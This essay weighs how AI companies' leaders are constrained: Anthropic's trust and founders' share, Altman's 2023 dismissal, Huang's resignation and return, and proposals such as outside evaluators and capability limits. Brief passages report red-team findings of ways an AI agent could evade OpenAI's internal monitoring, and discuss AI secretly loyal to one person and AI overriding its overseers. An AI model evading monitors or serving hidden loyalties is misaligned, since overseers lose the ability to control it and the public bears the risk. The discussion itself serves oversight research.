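Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the month before, describes who would control the company afterwards. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects and can remove a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the choice of the remaining directors, so ordinary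 shareholders can't outvote them on those matters even by voting together.

Four founders are enough to decide how to use that share. If no majority of the founders agrees, its votes follow those of the public shareholders, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

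OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a nonprofit foundation that controls its commercial company but owns only 26% of it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) compares this arrangement with Anthropic's, and the table adds details from Anthropic's filing.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The trust chooses four of seven, and the founders' share normally decides the other three | The foundation appoints and can remove all of them |
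| Who decides whether to release a risky model | The filing doesn't make this clear | The chief executive or a delegate, but the foundation's safety committee can halt a release |
| Main doubt about independence | The founders helped choose the first trustees | Many directors sit on both the foundation's board and the company's |

The four directors chosen by the trust could in principle outvote the three chosen by shareholders and dismiss Dario Amodei as Anthropic's chief executive, although the founders could keep him on the board. The trust's directors have this majority only when all four of their seats are filled. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that one of the four was empty in early October 2026. That left three directors from each group, and the chief executive could break ties.

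Someone may also be able to overrule the trust. Fortune (2026) reported that before the share sale, a large enough majority of investors could abolish it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the new filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees support them. Protecting the trust from investors may therefore have made it more dependent on the people it is supposed to check.

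Founders have even more control at some other companies. Mark Zuckerberg has long held most of the votes at Meta, so the other shareholders can't remove him. Governments can regulate these companies, but they rarely have a direct say in who runs them.

### OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman

In June 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at a Bloomberg conference that it was important that the board could fire him. The board fired him on November 17, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and OpenAI reinstated him within days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board.

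OpenAI hired a law firm to review the affair and published a summary in March 2024. The review found that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because they worried about the safety of OpenAI's products. It concluded that they had been entitled to dismiss him, but that his conduct had not required it. It also found that they had moved quickly, without conducting a full inquiry or giving him a chance to answer their concerns.

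The public learned more about those concerns in the spring of 2026, when a lawsuit by Elon Musk came to trial. Musk co-founded OpenAI, left in 2018 and later started a rival AI company. He accused Altman and others of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of Altman's "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He said the board had asked him for the document presenting this evidence, and that Altman had undermined executives and set them against each other (Reuters). Helen Toner, another of the directors, said the removal had no single cause and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, Newsday reported.

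Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified that Altman told different people opposite things and had at times deceived her (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

Altman disputed all this. He called himself honest and trustworthy, said there had been "misunderstandings", and denied trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Musk's lawyer listed four former colleagues who had testified that Altman lied to or misled them. Altman replied that he wasn't aware of their testimony but didn't agree with it, The Mendocino Voice reported.

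The testimony is stronger evidence than the board's original statement because people who had worked above and below Altman gave it under oath. But their opinions were not independent, since Sutskever and Murati had long discussed removing Altman. Both now run their own AI companies, and Sutskever has said he regrets his part in the dismissal. The employees who wanted Altman back are not neutral witnesses either, since many stood to make money from a planned share sale.

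The case provides clearer evidence about constraints than about character. The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but the company could not function without its staff and investors, who supported him. They were his winning coalition, in Bueno de Mesquita's terms, and could also have forced him out if they had turned against him. If AI did most of the company's work, employees' threat to quit would no longer protect or restrain a chief executive, and the outcome might depend on who could give the AI instructions.

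### Nvidia and Jensen Huang

Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train advanced AI. Its co-founder, Jensen Huang, resigned as chief executive on November 12, 2026. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* (Martin, 2026) reports that four days earlier, the board had said it would investigate his relationship with a technology executive whom US officials reportedly suspected of being a Chinese spy. Nvidia gave no reason when it announced the resignation. Huang has acknowledged being unfaithful to his wife but disputes that the woman was a Chinese agent.

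On November 17, Nvidia's chair said the board did not intend to bring Huang back. Six days later, it voted unanimously to do so. In between, the directors faced pressure from a sharp fall in Nvidia's share price and a campaign for Huang by Musk and many other technology founders, according to Nolan (2026) in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*. President Trump publicly called for Huang's return the day before the announcement and afterwards said he had convinced the board, according to Orton (2026) in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*.

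Nvidia gave a different explanation, saying the directors had met Huang several times and were satisfied with his candor and ability to lead. It said input from senior US officials had made them confident he posed no security risk, and added that its investigation would continue. The company also set up a committee of independent directors to oversee export controls and national security, and began looking for a chief compliance officer.

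At a Senate hearing on December 3, Huang apologized for falling short of Nvidia's standards, PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He also said Nvidia had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

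OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman because they thought he was misleading them, which would have made it impossible to oversee him. Huang resigned over a different matter, and his board added new checks when it took him back. Both men returned, but boards and investors do sometimes force founders out for good, as Uber's investors did with Travis Kalanick in 2017.

Keeping a leader out can be expensive. Nvidia's shares were up about a third at midday on the day Huang returned, adding roughly a trillion dollars to the company's value. Directors who answer to shareholders will find it very hard to keep out someone whose presence seems to be worth that much, whatever they think of the person's conduct.

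Trump's part in the affair suggests a further problem. Drazen and Ozbay's research on appointed leaders implies that an executive who owes a job partly to a head of government has a reason to return the favor. Political pressure over who runs a company can therefore weaken one check on power without providing a better one.

### Promises made before and after the companies grew

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that said it wanted to be free of the need to make money. It added a commercial arm in 2019, with a cap on investors' returns, and turned that arm into a more conventional company in October 2025. OpenAI says it made these changes because building advanced AI costs far more than donors would give. Musk has sued, calling the changes a betrayal, and OpenAI says his lawsuit is an attempt to harm a competitor.

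The nonprofit did keep control. Ellen Aprill, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the final agreement protects OpenAI's mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. But she worries that directors who sit on both boards will be dazzled by the possible profits.

Anthropic's promises have changed too. Its 2023 policy committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In September 2026, Amodei argued that AI companies must slow down so that safety work can catch up. But Umoh points out in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that Amodei's proposed limits depend on the whole industry acting together. Anthropic reasons that if it stopped alone, less careful rivals would carry on.

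Anthropic's leaders also had no extra votes before the share sale. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the new share was meant to protect them from pressure by outside shareholders. That is a reasonable aim for a company that says it may have to put safety before profit, but the share protects the founders just as well if they put profit first.

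Anthropic also kept its promise to let its Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a growing number of directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described the plan, and the trust now has the right to elect most of the board.

None of this shows that power changed anyone's character. Like Ben in the earlier example of guilt and temptation, someone can keep a promise only while keeping it requires little sacrifice, or a leader may sincerely conclude that a promise no longer serves its purpose. Outsiders can't easily tell these explanations apart. In these few cases, though, promises that companies wrote into shares or legal agreements lasted better than those that depended on their leaders' continued willingness to keep them.

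### Choosing leaders for character

In Bendahan and colleagues' experiment, how leaders used a little power was a better guide than an honesty test. A board choosing the head of an AI company should therefore find out how each candidate has treated people who couldn't fight back and reacted to being overruled.

Much of the testimony about Altman was evidence of this kind, but it became public only because of a lawsuit. Companies can also pay or pressure former employees to keep quiet. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticize it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he hadn't known about the threat to their shares and was embarrassed by it, and OpenAI dropped the terms. Vetting would work better if such agreements were illegal for people who work on advanced AI.

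Vetting can't do much about founders, because they are already in charge. It is more useful for choosing the government officials who oversee them, the directors and trustees who are supposed to restrain them, and their successors. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people for Anthropic's trust is "a gamble of sorts" on their character.

A trustee needs a slightly different character from a chief executive. A trustee has to be willing to say no to talented, well-meaning people after years of working with them. None of the tests of honesty or dark traits measures this willingness directly. Even after excellent vetting, power may still worsen the chosen person's character.

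### Dividing control among several people

Madison's argument for dividing power applies to companies as well as governments. Suppose one executive could secretly change whom a company's AI obeys, and there is a 10% chance that they would. If the change instead needed approval from three of five people, each with an independent 10% chance of agreeing, the risk would fall to about 0.9%.

That figure assumes that the five decide independently. If there were a 50% chance that they would all follow the same leader, the risk would be about 5.4%. Dividing control among people who were hired by the same person, share the same beliefs and hear the same arguments therefore reduces the risk much less than it seems to.

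In *Reasonable and Unreasonable Men* (2026), the writer Ian Leslie suggests that Anthropic's unity might make it more dangerous than OpenAI. He describes Anthropic's staff as idealistic, thoughtful and unusually united behind Amodei, and OpenAI as full of warring factions. OpenAI's history gives this some support, since its divisions led to the only attempt by an AI company's board to remove a leader for lack of candor. But that attempt failed, and factions may also hide safety problems from one another.

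Dividing control also has drawbacks. A trust that can block reckless decisions can also block wise ones, just as the parliaments that limited European monarchs could. Dividing control between rival companies rather than within them prolongs the race that both Altman and Amodei say they want to slow.

### Rules against AI that serves one person

"AI-Enabled Coups", a Forethought report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, recommends rules that forbid AI systems from helping anyone seize power illegally. It also recommends that independent experts inspect models and training data for secret loyalties, and that security be strict enough to stop even a company's senior executives from tampering with them.

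The evidence on constraints is the strongest support for these rules. An AI that refused illegal orders from everyone, including its maker's chief executive, would preserve some of the protection that human soldiers and officials provide. Such a rule would also work without anyone judging the leader's character.

It is hard to decide whom an AI should obey when people disagree. In *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026), an Anthropic spokesperson says the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. This rule sensibly guards against an AI seizing power for itself, but it could help someone misuse the AI if that person is its only overseer.

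An AI that can refuse its overseers has some power of its own. Mills reports that some people at Anthropic think humanity should eventually hand certain decisions to very capable AI, and that Amodei has said this about some safety-critical decisions. Executives at OpenAI and Meta have criticized the idea. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued for human control. Amodei has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions than AI would.

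Narrow rules avoid most of this dispute. An AI could refuse to hide instructions from auditors or to train a successor that is secretly loyal to one person, without deciding anything else for humanity. These rules would still not cover the slow route to power that Hadshar describes, in which every step is legal.

### Outside evaluators with inside access

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organizations. The four organizations publish their findings independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

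Two outside researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored the AI agents it used internally. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. It also reports that OpenAI was not monitoring one important kind of training when the tests began. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to that training for its most capable models.

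Publicity seems to restrain powerful people, although the evidence is mixed. If AI executives respond as the Brazilian mayors did, behaving better only where others are likely to notice, evaluators will mostly improve the conduct they are allowed to examine. Evaluators currently examine models and safety measures more than executives' private instructions, so they might miss an executive's attempt to make a model personally loyal.

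Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. The comparison overstates the evaluators' power, because bank examiners have legal authority. A company that has invited evaluators in can also ask them to leave, and the evaluators cannot stop a release. Their access would be a much stronger constraint if a law required it and an executive could not end it.

### Agreed limits on capability

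Limiting AI's capabilities would reduce the power of whoever controls it. On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. They said they would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

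OpenAI suggested measuring capability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published his company's figures and offered to cooperate, but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes models useful. A company that wanted to get ahead could technically comply with the agreement while building a much more capable model.

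The best evidence for limits on leaders' power comes from the experiments in which leaders became more selfish when given more options. Slower AI progress would also make gains in power less sudden, leaving more time to see how leaders handle them.

Limiting AI's capabilities does not determine who controls the models that are still permitted. One person with sole control of many copies of a permitted model could still be very dangerous. Companies or countries that stayed out of the agreement could also overtake those that joined. And if a few companies set the limits among themselves, they would be deciding for everyone else. Sam Altman warned against this in August, saying he feared that a handful of companies or people could end up controlling AI, and that the public could accept this out of fear of AI's dangers (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*).

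### Why character matters most early on

Someone has to build each of these constraints, and the people in charge now can help or obstruct that work. This is the best argument for still paying attention to character. George Washington's willingness to give up power mattered partly because he was the first president, and his successors treated leaving after two terms as a tradition for more than a century.

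The earlier committee example illustrates how large this effect might be. When power made everyone's conduct worse, a randomly chosen leader had a 6.7% risk of disaster without constraints and about 0.13% with strong ones. Suppose an ordinary founder has a 30% chance of leaving strong constraints behind, and an unusually public-spirited one has a 60% chance. The risk from the next leader would then be about 4.7% after the ordinary founder and 2.8% after the public-spirited one. The founder's character would make this difference even if it didn't affect how the founder used power, and later leaders would also pose less risk for as long as the constraints lasted.

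OpenAI's founders disagreed about control from early on. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that Musk had wanted a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla, and had wanted control to pass to his children after his death. It also reports that Musk told the court he was defending OpenAI's original safety mission. Whichever account is closer to the truth, a few people's wishes affected who could remove whom at OpenAI long before the company was worth much.

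People judging today's leaders can therefore look beyond general decency and ask whether a leader has created a body that could dismiss them, let others choose its members, and left it alone after an unwelcome decision. Anthropic's founders have created such a body, a trust, but they helped choose its first trustees. The trust has not yet publicly opposed them on anything important, so nobody knows whether they would accept its opposition.

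### The case against trusting anyone with such power

Leslie accepts that Amodei means well, but objects that his good intentions keep leading him to conclude that Anthropic should become richer and more powerful. In Leslie's description, Anthropic believes that someone will build superintelligence whatever Anthropic does, that whoever builds it will have enormous power, and that Anthropic had therefore better build it first. Western countries learned over several centuries to constrain or abolish their kings, and Leslie sees no reason to think human nature has improved since.

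Amodei can answer that he has called for more government regulation and asked Congress to let AI companies coordinate a slowdown without breaking competition law. A person who only wanted power would have less reason to do either. Leslie acknowledges this, but notes that a slowdown could also serve Anthropic's interests.

One weakness of the argument that a good company should win the race is that every company can make it, whatever its motives. If five rivals each believe they are the safest, at least four of them are wrong. Outsiders' measures of character are too imprecise to show which one is right, and the people inside each company have the least independent view of its character.

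Choosing one leader well would also not be enough, because power outlasts the person who first holds it. In the committee example, the best of ten candidates still had a 2% risk of disaster when power made everyone worse and nothing constrained them. With ten successive leaders chosen this way and left unconstrained, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 18%. With ten randomly chosen leaders under strong constraints, it would be about 1.3%.
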